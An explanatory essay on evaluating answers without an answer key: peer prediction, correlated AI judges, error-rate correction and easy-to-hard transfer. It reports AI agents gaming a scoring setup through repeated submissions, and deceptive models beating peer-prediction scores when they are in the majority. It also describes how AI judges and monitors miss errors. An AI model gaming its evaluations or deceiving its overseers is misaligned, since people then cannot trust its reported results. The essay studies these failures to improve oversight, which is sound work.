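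Now suppose that Anna always does the work, and that Bob and Charlie know at least one of the three will. If they also believe that everyone who works hard reaches the same answer, they can win the prize only by working hard too, so one conscientious forecaster is enough to rule out the lazy outcomes.

That last belief is a strong assumption. On a disputed question, two people may work equally hard and reach very different answers. And if all careful forecasters rely on the same flawed model of pandemics, the scheme pays them to report what that model predicts.

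Karger and colleagues tested the incentive in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online. Each answered ten questions about the end of that month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. In one group, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the real outcomes won $100 each. In another, the prizes went to the five who came closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The control group's prizes went to people drawn at random. The table gives each group's median error on a scale where the control group's mean is 0 and lower is better:

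| What the prize rewarded | People | Error of central forecasts | Error across the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Nothing (random draw) | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Each person's central forecast was the value they thought the outcome was equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Reciprocal scoring and rewarding accuracy directly worked about equally well on these forecasts, and both beat the control. The full-range measure also scored people's estimates of unusually high and low outcomes. On that measure, reciprocal scoring still beat the control but did worse than rewarding accuracy directly, and a gap this large would be unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.03).

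Lehmann points out that prediction in the trial went only one way. Participants predicted the forecasts of superforecasters, whom they had reason to think far better informed and who were competing for an accuracy prize. Two panels forecasting 2060 would each have only the other's forecasts to predict. The trial's questions also resolved within four weeks, so it provides little evidence about whether the incentive improves forecasts decades ahead.

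Karger and colleagues list four ways the method can fail:

- **Expected bias.** Forecasters who think the other group is too optimistic will shade their own answers to match. The paper's remedy is to recruit people with strong records, so that nobody expects a bias.
- **Private information.** Someone who has read an important article in a little-known language should ignore it if the other group hasn't seen it. Larger groups help. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.
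- **Laziness.** Forecasters may settle for an easy guess. Organisers can require visible contributions to discussions and reward good explanations.
- **Cheating.** Friends in different groups can agree on their answers in advance, so organisers should keep membership secret.

The calculation about private information is too optimistic unless people share what they find. If only one of 50 people reads the article and tells nobody, the group's median will hardly move. The remedy for bias also works badly on the questions where the method would be most useful, because nobody has a strong record of forecasting 40 years ahead.

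In a second study, two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how 13 government policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. Lehmann reports that the teams' medians were fairly similar. This shows that the method can produce a stable ranking of policies, but not that the ranking is accurate. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that the method would be worth using on catastrophic risks even if the gains were modest and reached only one to five years ahead.

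### Do these rewards work on people?

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such schemes. Most come with a proof that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no one can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. But Lehmann calls the evidence that they work in practice "sparse and weak" and doesn't yet recommend them for science, policy or business. The main obstacle is complexity, because people can't respond to an incentive they don't understand.

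People who do understand a scheme may exploit it. In one experiment, participants played a simple game based on peer prediction, which scores a report by how well it helps to predict other people's reports. They saw how much each combination of answers would pay, and over many rounds they learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more than the truth. The test was harsh, since colluding was easy and telling the truth took no effort, but the reward made players less truthful than a group on fixed pay.

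Most studies of the Bayesian truth serum avoid this problem by telling participants that honest answers will earn the most, without explaining the scoring. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method, and it often works. In one study, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical, but gave 44% when the donation was real. Another group, asked hypothetically but told that honesty would pay, said 47%. People responded to the claim, and they might have responded the same way if there had been no formula.

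Choice-matching suits long-range forecasts because it ties them to something people can check sooner. In Lehmann's illustration, respondents predict how much of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100 and whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. Each person's reward depends partly on how well people who gave the same answer about 2100 predict the milestone. A sceptic about 2100 should then want to give the same answer as other sceptics, because they are likely to share the sceptic's view of the milestone.

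That works only if people think the answers to the two questions go together. A study in Warsaw paired willingness to pay for solar panels with willingness to pay for reforestation. Only 54% of people expected the two to rise together, and a quarter expected the opposite.

The most encouraging evidence is that basing people's pay on each other's answers can make them work harder. Participants in one trial had to guess which of two boxes of marbles was the real one, and could do an unpaid task to draw a marble from it before guessing. Those whose pay depended on other participants' answers did more of this work than those on fixed pay, though less than those paid for guessing correctly. The extra draws made their guesses more accurate. This is useful when judges can get more evidence by working harder, as these participants always could, but an epigrapher can't recover the lost letters that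 way.

### Peer prediction for language models

A language model can learn from a scoring rule without understanding it, because training pushes the model towards whatever the rule rewards. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) therefore tries peer prediction on AI systems. The method needs several models that answer the same question and another model, called the expert, that can be much weaker than the others.

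For each pair of answers, one is the source and the other is the target. The expert first estimates how likely the target's answer is when it sees only the question. It then sees the source's answer and estimates again. The source earns

score = ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

If the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 30%, the source earns ln 3, or 1.10. If a misleading answer lowers the estimate to 5%, the source loses 0.69. The program repeats this for every pair and adds up each model's scores, never using the correct answer.

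The main theorem assumes that all the models and experts share the same beliefs about how the participants' answers are related. Under that assumption, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward on average. The proof relies mainly on the fact that scrambling an answer can never make it more informative about someone else's. A second theorem allows beliefs to differ within limits. It shows that honesty is approximately an equilibrium if all the beliefs are drawn independently from one common distribution and there are enough participants and experts. Neither theorem rules out that models could gain by deceiving together.

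In the theorem, a model is honest if it reports its personal answer unchanged, whether or not that answer is true. If every model has learned the modern edition of the Cyprus inscription and sincerely answers "from their own means", all of them are honest in this sense, even if the mason carved "in year".

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers that scored well on peer prediction. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Having an AI judge choose the better answers worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

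Other experiments tested whether the scores could distinguish honest models from models told to deceive. AI judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction got better as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues explain that a capable expert can mostly work out the answer alone, so the source makes little difference. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so a misleading answer harms the expert's prediction more and lowers the source's score more.

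Detecting deception is easier than detecting error. The researchers also measured how well the scores for individual answers correlated with whether the answers were correct:

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

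Peer prediction did better with small experts, and AI judges did better with large ones. None of the correlations was high. The paper attributes this to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome, but that explains only part of the low correlations. If the scores followed a bell curve and perfectly separated an even mix of right and wrong answers, the correlation would still be about 0.8.

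Results averaged over whole subjects look much better in mathematics and biology, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.82, but the correlation was only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. In mathematics, models that reason well often agree because the answer is correct. Models restoring a lost phrase are more likely to agree because they were trained on the same books, and given the near-zero correlation in the humanities, there is little reason to expect the method to help with such restorations.

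The scores also depend on how many of the models are deceptive. When one of the four was deceptive, it scored lower than the honest ones. When two or three were deceptive and the expert had 7 billion parameters, the deceptive models scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest models still scored higher when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were.

### When the cue beats the truth

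Several honest models can also be wrong together. In the earlier shared-cue example, the raters followed an irrelevant cue (whether a claim cited a precise figure) 90% of the time, and peer prediction gives them high rewards.

If the expert knows exactly how the raters' answers are related, the average score for a pair equals the mutual information between their answers, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. For two raters who each accept half of the claims and agree on a share a of them, it is

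information = 1 + a × log₂(a) + (1 − a) × log₂(1 − a) bits

It is 0 if they agree on half of the claims, as they would by chance, and 1 if they always agree. The formula gives these results:

| Type of rater | Agreement | Shared information | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the cue 90% of the time | 82% | 0.32 bits | 50% |
| Detect the truth 60% of the time | 52% | 0.001 bits | 60% |
| Detect the truth 80% of the time | 68% | 0.10 bits | 80% |

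The cue-followers score more than 250 times as high as raters who detect the truth 60% of the time, and three times as high as raters who are right on 80% of the claims, even though the cue-followers' answers are worthless. The score depends only on how closely raters follow the same thing, so raters who follow the truth score higher only if they can detect it as reliably as they can detect the cue.

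Cue-followers can come out on top even when they are a minority. Suppose that 98 out of 100 raters detect the truth 60% of the time and the other two follow the cue. Each cue-follower shares 0.32 bits with the other and nothing with the remaining 98. Each of the 98 shares about 0.001 bits with each of the 97 others like it, for a total of 0.11 bits, which is less than a cue-follower's 0.32.

This is consistent with the theorem. Qiu and colleagues compare reporting one's own answer with distorting it, and a rater who finds precise figures convincing and says so is reporting honestly. But training can also change how a model forms its answer. A model rewarded when other models' answers help predict its own has a strong incentive to rely on whatever they all notice most easily.

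### Diverse raters, more questions and different training

One reply is that different raters will follow different cues, which should cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine AI judges from seven model families. They decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would hold as much information:

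effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nine judges whose errors have an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding any number of judges with the same average correlation would raise that only to 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The judges' unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the questions and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best judge clearly beat the panel. Choosing just one judge from each family lowered the effective number of independent votes to 1.9, and the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies. By a rough estimate, panels of people were worth 4 to 6 independent votes on the same tasks, so human panels may gain more from extra members.

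The most capable models may be the least independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared judges choosing the better of two responses. Three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were each right 91–93% of the time. But their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models made more similar errors.

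Mixing strong and weak models made the panel more independent. Errors of leading models and small open models correlated at only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But independent errors help only if the added judges aren't too inaccurate. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly below the 93.3% that the three leading models reached alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

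Using a different kind of judge didn't remove the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, which returns choices and scores instead of text. The language models also made nearly all of Jev's confident errors.

A second reply is to ask many questions, which defeats the crudest form of collusion. If raters approve everything, their answers match as often on different questions as on the same one, and a scheme can be designed not to pay for that kind of agreement. This doesn't work against the cue-followers, because they agree 82% of the time when they judge the same claim but only 50% when they judge different ones, so their agreement looks informative. Asking a million questions would give a more precise estimate of the 0.32 bits of information their answers share, but wouldn't reduce it.

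Asking more questions can also create false confidence in the result. Hossain and colleagues compared preferred and rejected responses with ten judges, sampling 100 pairs at a time. The difference looked statistically significant in 79% of samples when they counted all 1,000 votes as separate evidence, but in only 52% when they counted each pair as one piece of evidence.

A third reply is to train the raters on different data. This should help when the shared mistake comes from a source that can be left out of some raters' training data. Researchers could train one restoration model without any edition that includes a particular editor's conjecture. If that model still proposed the same words as another model, their agreement would be better evidence for those words. But both models would still learn from other inscriptions, and could both favor common formulas even where a mason used unusual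 wording. Hossain and colleagues found that retraining one model from a different random starting point helped little. The errors of the two versions correlated at 0.36–0.39, compared with 0.24 for different models, and adding the second version increased the effective number of judges by only 0.11.

Researchers could calculate these correlations only because they had answer keys. The errors of a panel judging lost texts may be more or less correlated than these judges' errors, and no one can tell which from the votes alone.

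### Estimating error rates without an answer key

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a statistical method that seems to get around this. It estimates how often the people who compile patients' records make mistakes when nobody knows the true response. The method starts with a provisional answer to each question, such as the majority vote. It then estimates how often each rater gives each wrong answer, recalculates the likely answers with more weight on the better raters, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

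Three raters and some algebra show how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose that their errors are independent, and that each rater is equally accurate on true and false claims. Let q be twice a rater's accuracy minus 1, so that it is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. Let c be twice the agreement between two raters minus 1. Then

c₁₂ = q₁ × q₂, and so q₁ = √( c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃ )

If the three pairs of raters agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of claims, the values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula gives q₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so the first rater is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% and 70% for the others. This calculation doesn't require the correct answers, but it does require assuming that the raters do better than guessing, because raters who were wrong 90%, 80% and 70% of the time would produce the same agreement.

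If three raters follow the cue, each pair agrees on 82% of claims, so every c is 0.64 and every q is 0.8. The formula then gives each of them an accuracy of 90%, although they are right only half of the time. The 90% is how often they follow the cue. If a fourth rater is right on 90% of claims, that rater agrees with each of the others half of the time, so the formula gives the only good rater an accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing.

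Assuming independent errors can also lead to the wrong answer, even when the accuracy assigned to each rater is correct. Suppose two raters are each right 65% of the time and always give the same answer, while a third, independent rater is right 75% of the time. The pair says yes and the third says no. If both answers start out equally likely, counting three separate votes gives odds of (0.65/0.35)² / (0.75/0.25), or 1.15 to 1 in favour of yes. But the pair's second vote adds no information, and counting the pair once gives odds of 0.62 to 1, so the answer is probably no.

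*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that this kind of mistake can persist however many judges vote. It replaces the assumption of independence with a model that includes a term for how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote alike. If these tendencies are the same for true and false claims, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with the weights corrected for repetition. If they differ, the pattern of agreement is itself evidence about the answer. The new model beat the older methods on three real tasks: judging relevance, toxicity and summaries.

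Correcting for repetition doesn't always help much. Kohli found that Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% on one test, where a plain majority vote scored 72.0%, and 89.5% on another, where the majority scored 88.7%. A method that weighted judges by how their errors correlated did better than the majority on one test and worse on another, even though it used correct answers to set the weights.

A statistical model can detect that three of four judges usually agree with each other and the fourth doesn't, and can count the three as little more than one vote. But it can't determine from the votes alone whether the three or the fourth judge is right. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend first testing the judges on a small set of questions with trusted answers, to find out how accurate they are and which mistakes they share.

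## How far does success on questions with known answers carry over?

Testing judges on questions with trusted answers measures their accuracy only on those questions. An evaluator who uses these questions as a proxy for ones that nobody can answer has to assume that the judges will be about as accurate on both. Researchers rely on the same assumption when they hide parts of surviving texts, run backtests on past events or pay people to carry out research ideas.

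Nobody can directly check whether success on questions with known answers carries over to questions without them. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, a developer wants an AI agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest, so the developer trains the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty well, the agent could predict their results perfectly and still design poor experiments.

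The inference depends on four premises:

1. The known questions resemble the unknown ones in whatever makes them hard. An evaluator can match visible features such as length, subject and date, but has to assume that no hidden difference matters. There is often reason to expect one, since people tend to answer the easier questions first.
2. Raters make similar errors on both sets. An evaluator can measure how often they accept wrong answers on the known set, but can only assume that the rate is the same on the other.
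3. There is no leakage. Evaluators can be fairly sure of this with unpublished documents and future events, but rarely with anything that has been online for years.
4. Nobody has trained or adjusted the system to do well on this particular test. A developer can make sure of this by using the test only once, but outsiders usually have to take the developer's word for it.

Two studies give reason to doubt that errors stay similar from one set of questions to another. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) compared rankings of models based on an AI verifier's verdicts with rankings based on the correct answers. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.81 on one set of competition mathematics problems, but 0.75 and 0.73 on two harder sets. In *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), AI judges held up well under stress tests on two benchmarks and less well on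 a third.

People may also misjudge where an AI judge will go wrong. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) reports that human and AI judges can agree on which summaries are better and still find different cases hard. The AI judges had relatively more trouble checking a summary against its source, while people had relatively more trouble judging its coherence.

### Correcting for raters' mistakes

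If the premises hold, an evaluator can use the proxy task to estimate how many of the unknown answers are right. Sensitivity is the share of right outputs that raters accept. Specificity is the share of wrong outputs that they reject, so the false approval rate is 1 minus specificity. The outputs that raters accept include some right ones and some wrong ones:

approval = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

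Solving for the true share gives

true share = (approval + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for screening tests.

Suppose raters approve 70% of a system's outputs, with a sensitivity of 0.85 (they approve 85% of correct outputs) and a specificity of 0.60 (they reject 60% of incorrect ones). The share of outputs that are correct is then 0.30 / 0.45, or about 67%. If the outputs become more persuasive, as they can after training on approval, and specificity falls to 0.40, the same 70% approval rate implies that only 0.10 / 0.25, or 40%, are correct. An evaluator who kept using the old specificity would still report 67%.

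The raw approval rate is most misleading when few answers are right. If only 10% of the outputs were right, the raters with a specificity of 0.60 would still approve 44.5% of them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the correction works even if the known and unknown sets have different shares of right answers, provided the raters' sensitivity and specificity are the same on both. An evaluator can then measure these rates on a set that is half right and apply them to speculative ideas that are mostly wrong.

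Their method also gives a margin of error. If the evaluator measured the error rates on 100 right and 100 wrong outputs, the 95% interval around the 67% would run from about 55% to 80%, no matter how many outputs of unknown correctness the raters judged. In simulations where the assumption held, these intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the raw approval rate almost never did.

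The formula can occasionally show that the assumption is false. With the original error rates, an approval rate of 90% would give a true share of 111%. That is impossible, so unless the excess is due to chance, the error rates must have changed. A result between 0% and 100% doesn't show that they stayed the same.

### When the error rates change

Reusing error rates can make an estimate worse than leaving it uncorrected. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two AI judges mark exam answers from two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Fiedler had the correct answers and could check the estimates. A positive figure means that Gemma 3 was ahead:

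| Biology questions | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference in accuracy | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Difference in raw approval | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |

The judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Qwen 2.5 than when they came from Gemma 3. Using one set of error rates for both models ignored this difference, and the correction magnified the resulting error because it divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. For Gemma 3's answers, that figure was only 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other. When Fiedler measured the error rates separately for each model, the first judge's estimate was close to zero, but its interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful.

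These error rates did not carry over between two models answering the same exam questions. Extrapolating from surviving texts to lost ones, or from next month's events to those of 2060, is a larger step.

The correction doesn't work for a judge that can barely tell right from wrong. Raters who follow an irrelevant cue accept half of the true claims and half of the false ones, so the formula divides zero by zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a related problem with an AI judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If such a judge reports no failures, only independent checks by people can set an upper limit on how many there were.

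### Designs that test the premises

Planting errors is the most direct way to test whether raters make similar mistakes on known and unknown items. The evaluator mixes outputs already known to be right or wrong in with the real ones. The raters aren't told which are which, so they judge both under the same conditions and can't take more care over the test items.

*DeepFact* (2026), Amazon's fact-checking study, used hidden claims in this way. Its final benchmark contains 944 claims and took more than 400 hours of experts' time. The first round of labelling took about two-thirds of the effort, and three later rounds of review took the rest. *DeepFact* warns that repeated updates could tune the benchmark to the tendencies of the AI system that challenges its labels, so the researchers schedule a new expert audit whenever updates have affected more than 5% of the verdicts.

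Invented errors may be easier to spot than an AI system's own, so when evaluators plant errors, they should, where possible, use wrong answers the system gave to questions with known answers. For example, a restoration model's mistakes on hidden text come from the same process as its mistakes on lost text.

Simulated worlds help when no one can observe the truth, because their designers know everything that happened in them. Scientists test temperature reconstructions on simulated climates for this reason. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) generated small worlds in which objects change owner, holder and condition. In some of its tasks, a model had to recover one hidden event or starting fact. Leakage is easy to avoid because a program can generate new worlds for every test. A designer can also run a simulated country twice, with and without a higher retirement age, and score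 answers about the effect of the change, which is impossible for a real country. The result still applies only to worlds that follow the designer's rules, and real employers and workers may behave differently.

To test whether difficulty matters, evaluators can use questions just beyond the range they can normally check. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts questions that experts can answer, then using the experts' answers as the key. This shows how people perform when a question is beyond them, with or without help from AI. An evaluator can also measure how accuracy changes as forecasts get longer or texts get more damaged, then put in the extra work to settle a few questions slightly past the usual limit. If the trend predicted those results, it is more reasonable to extend it a little further, although the trend could still fail to hold beyond that.

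Sealed predictions protect against leakage and against adjusting a system to the test, because nobody has the answers yet. The evaluator stores the outputs, their probabilities and the scoring rules where nobody can change them unnoticed. Before the second round of votes in their water-quality study, Alexander and Kling similarly recorded their predictions about the income and region tests in version control, which keeps a dated history of changes to files. They also note that the two newest models were available only under undated names, so anyone who repeats the study may reach a different model. Evaluators should therefore save the outputs as well as the instructions that produced them.

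### From easy questions to harder ones

Researchers can test transfer itself by training a model on easy questions and scoring it on harder ones whose answers they have withheld. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared this with training on hard questions directly:

share of benefit recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

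Hase and colleagues compared models' accuracy on hard questions after training on easy questions, after training on hard questions and with no training. If a model scores 50% with no training, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, easy training recovers 80% of the benefit of hard training. In their experiments, it usually recovered between 70% and 100%. For example, a model shown third-grade science problems did almost as well on college problems as one shown college problems. They suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has. They also found that the benefit may start to decline when the gap in difficulty between training and test questions is large.

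In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found much weaker transfer. They used the results of thousands of models to rate the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks, then divided each benchmark into ten levels. On one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, models trained on the easiest level improved on nearby levels, but the gains faded quickly from about the middle of the range. Across the benchmarks, training on questions far from the test level sometimes made models perform worse than they had before training.

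The two studies may disagree partly because they measured difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues relied mostly on human measures, such as school grade, which Kordi and colleagues found had little relation to how hard questions were for models. A set of college questions may therefore include many that are easy for a model. This can mislead evaluators, because a proxy task that looks as hard as the real one to a historian may be much easier for the AI system.

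Newer results are mixed too. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained on easier problems did not improve on harder ones, while models trained on harder problems could still solve the easy ones. But *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that, when a teacher model guided the training, training on grade-school mathematics problems and training on very difficult ones led to final average scores within two points of each other.

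A change of format may matter more than a change of difficulty. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training models only on easy versions of a task improved their performance on harder versions with most training methods. When the same procedure appeared in a different form, the benefit was close to zero or negative.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

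Other experiments imitate a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers have a small model label the training data, often wrongly, and train a larger model on those labels. They then check the larger model against correct answers that neither model saw in training. *Trust Functions* (2026) trained a filter to predict which of the small model's labels were correct. A larger model trained only on the labels that the filter predicted were correct did almost as well as one trained on correct answers.

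In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine AI agents to invent better methods for this problem. They measured success on a scale where 0 means no improvement over the weak teacher and 1 means matching a model trained on correct answers. On a task about which chatbot reply people prefer, two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods, while the agents reached 0.97 within five days.

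The agents' methods did not always carry over. The best one also worked on mathematics and code, but another worked on mathematics and failed on code. That method relied on the larger model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code. When researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's full training system, the gain was only 0.5 points, which could have been noise.

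The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. They never saw the correct labels, but they could submit any number of predictions and see the scores. On the mathematics task, one found that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. On the coding task, one grouped the solutions by which model had written them, then worked out which groups contained more correct solutions. Neither trick would help where the answers don't follow the same pattern. The researchers found that limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

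Some cases are more encouraging. In an August 2026 study, Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to make a model less deceptive. The best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger, and the model it produced remained safer in a different kind of test, an audit using long conversations.

### Misleading cues and unanswerable questions

Transfer can also fail because the questions with unknown answers contain a cue that the known ones lacked. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of getting language models to separate true statements from false ones without correct labels for the task at hand. Some methods used no labels at all, while others used labels from an easy task, such as judging which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that the model would distinguish true from false in the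 same way on harder material.

The researchers gave the models pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a cue to one solution in each pair at random. When the cue was a character who agreed with the solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In a test on political statements, the researchers asked whether each statement was factually correct, but almost every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than they matched whether it was true.

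The methods also did not distinguish questions that have a correct answer from those that don't. On a mixture of mathematics solutions and political value judgments, they assigned about as much confidence to the value judgments as to the mathematics. High confidence is therefore poor evidence that the model has found a correct answer when the question may not have one.

With a 70-billion-parameter model, the method that had learned only from comparing numbers was surprisingly good at telling safe computer commands from malicious ones. Given one of each, it ranked the safe one higher 87% of the time, but only 67% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model. Both models were fairly old, and newer ones may do better. But the researchers warn that in real use, with no correct labels, nobody would notice a failure like those in the other tests until it caused harm.

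All of these experiments use only questions that someone has answered. They support extending results to slightly harder questions in the same format, but they don't provide a standard amount by which to lower expected performance on questions that are much harder or in a different format. Evaluators have to measure how quickly performance falls in their own case.

### A study without an answer key

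Suppose an archive holds unpublished letters by a seventeenth-century merchant family. Damp has destroyed 1,000 passages, and an AI system proposes a wording for each. Three specialists will accept or reject the proposals by majority vote. The archive could proceed as follows:

1. Hide 600 legible passages that match the lost ones in length and subject, and have the system restore those too. Check that no copies of the letters exist in print. Then seal all 1,600 answers, the name of the exact model version and the plan for analysing the results. The archive can report that nobody changed the answers or the plan later, but it can't yet report anything about accuracy.
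2. Score the hidden passages. Suppose the system restored 240 of them correctly. The archive can report 40% accuracy on hidden passages. It can't claim 40% for the lost ones, which may be harder.
3. Mix the 600 test restorations with the 1,000 real ones, and give them to the specialists without saying which are which. Suppose they accept 204 of the 240 right restorations and 108 of the 360 wrong ones. The archive can report a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 70% for this panel and this system, but not for other panels or later versions of the model.
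4. Correct the approval rate. If the specialists accept 460 of the 1,000 real restorations, the formula gives 0.16 / 0.55, or 29%, with a 95% interval of about 20% to 38%. The archive can report this as an estimate that assumes the same error rates on lost passages. The interval covers only sampling error, so it doesn't allow for that assumption being wrong.
5. Test the assumption by comparing letters in different states of preservation. Suppose specificity is 80% in the best-preserved letters and 60% in the worst, and that most of the lost passages are in the worst. With a specificity of 60% and the same sensitivity, the estimate falls to 13%. At 54%, it would be zero. The archive should report how the estimate changes, but it can't present 13% as the lowest possible value.
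6. Choose 100 lost passages at random and try to recover them with better imaging. Suppose the new images reveal the wording of 40, and the sealed answers are right for 12. The archive can now report that the system was right on 30% of the recovered passages, with an interval of about 18% to 45%. This supports the estimate of 29% better than the one of 13%. But the 60 passages that remain unreadable may also be harder to restore, so the archive can't assume that the system was right on 30% of those.
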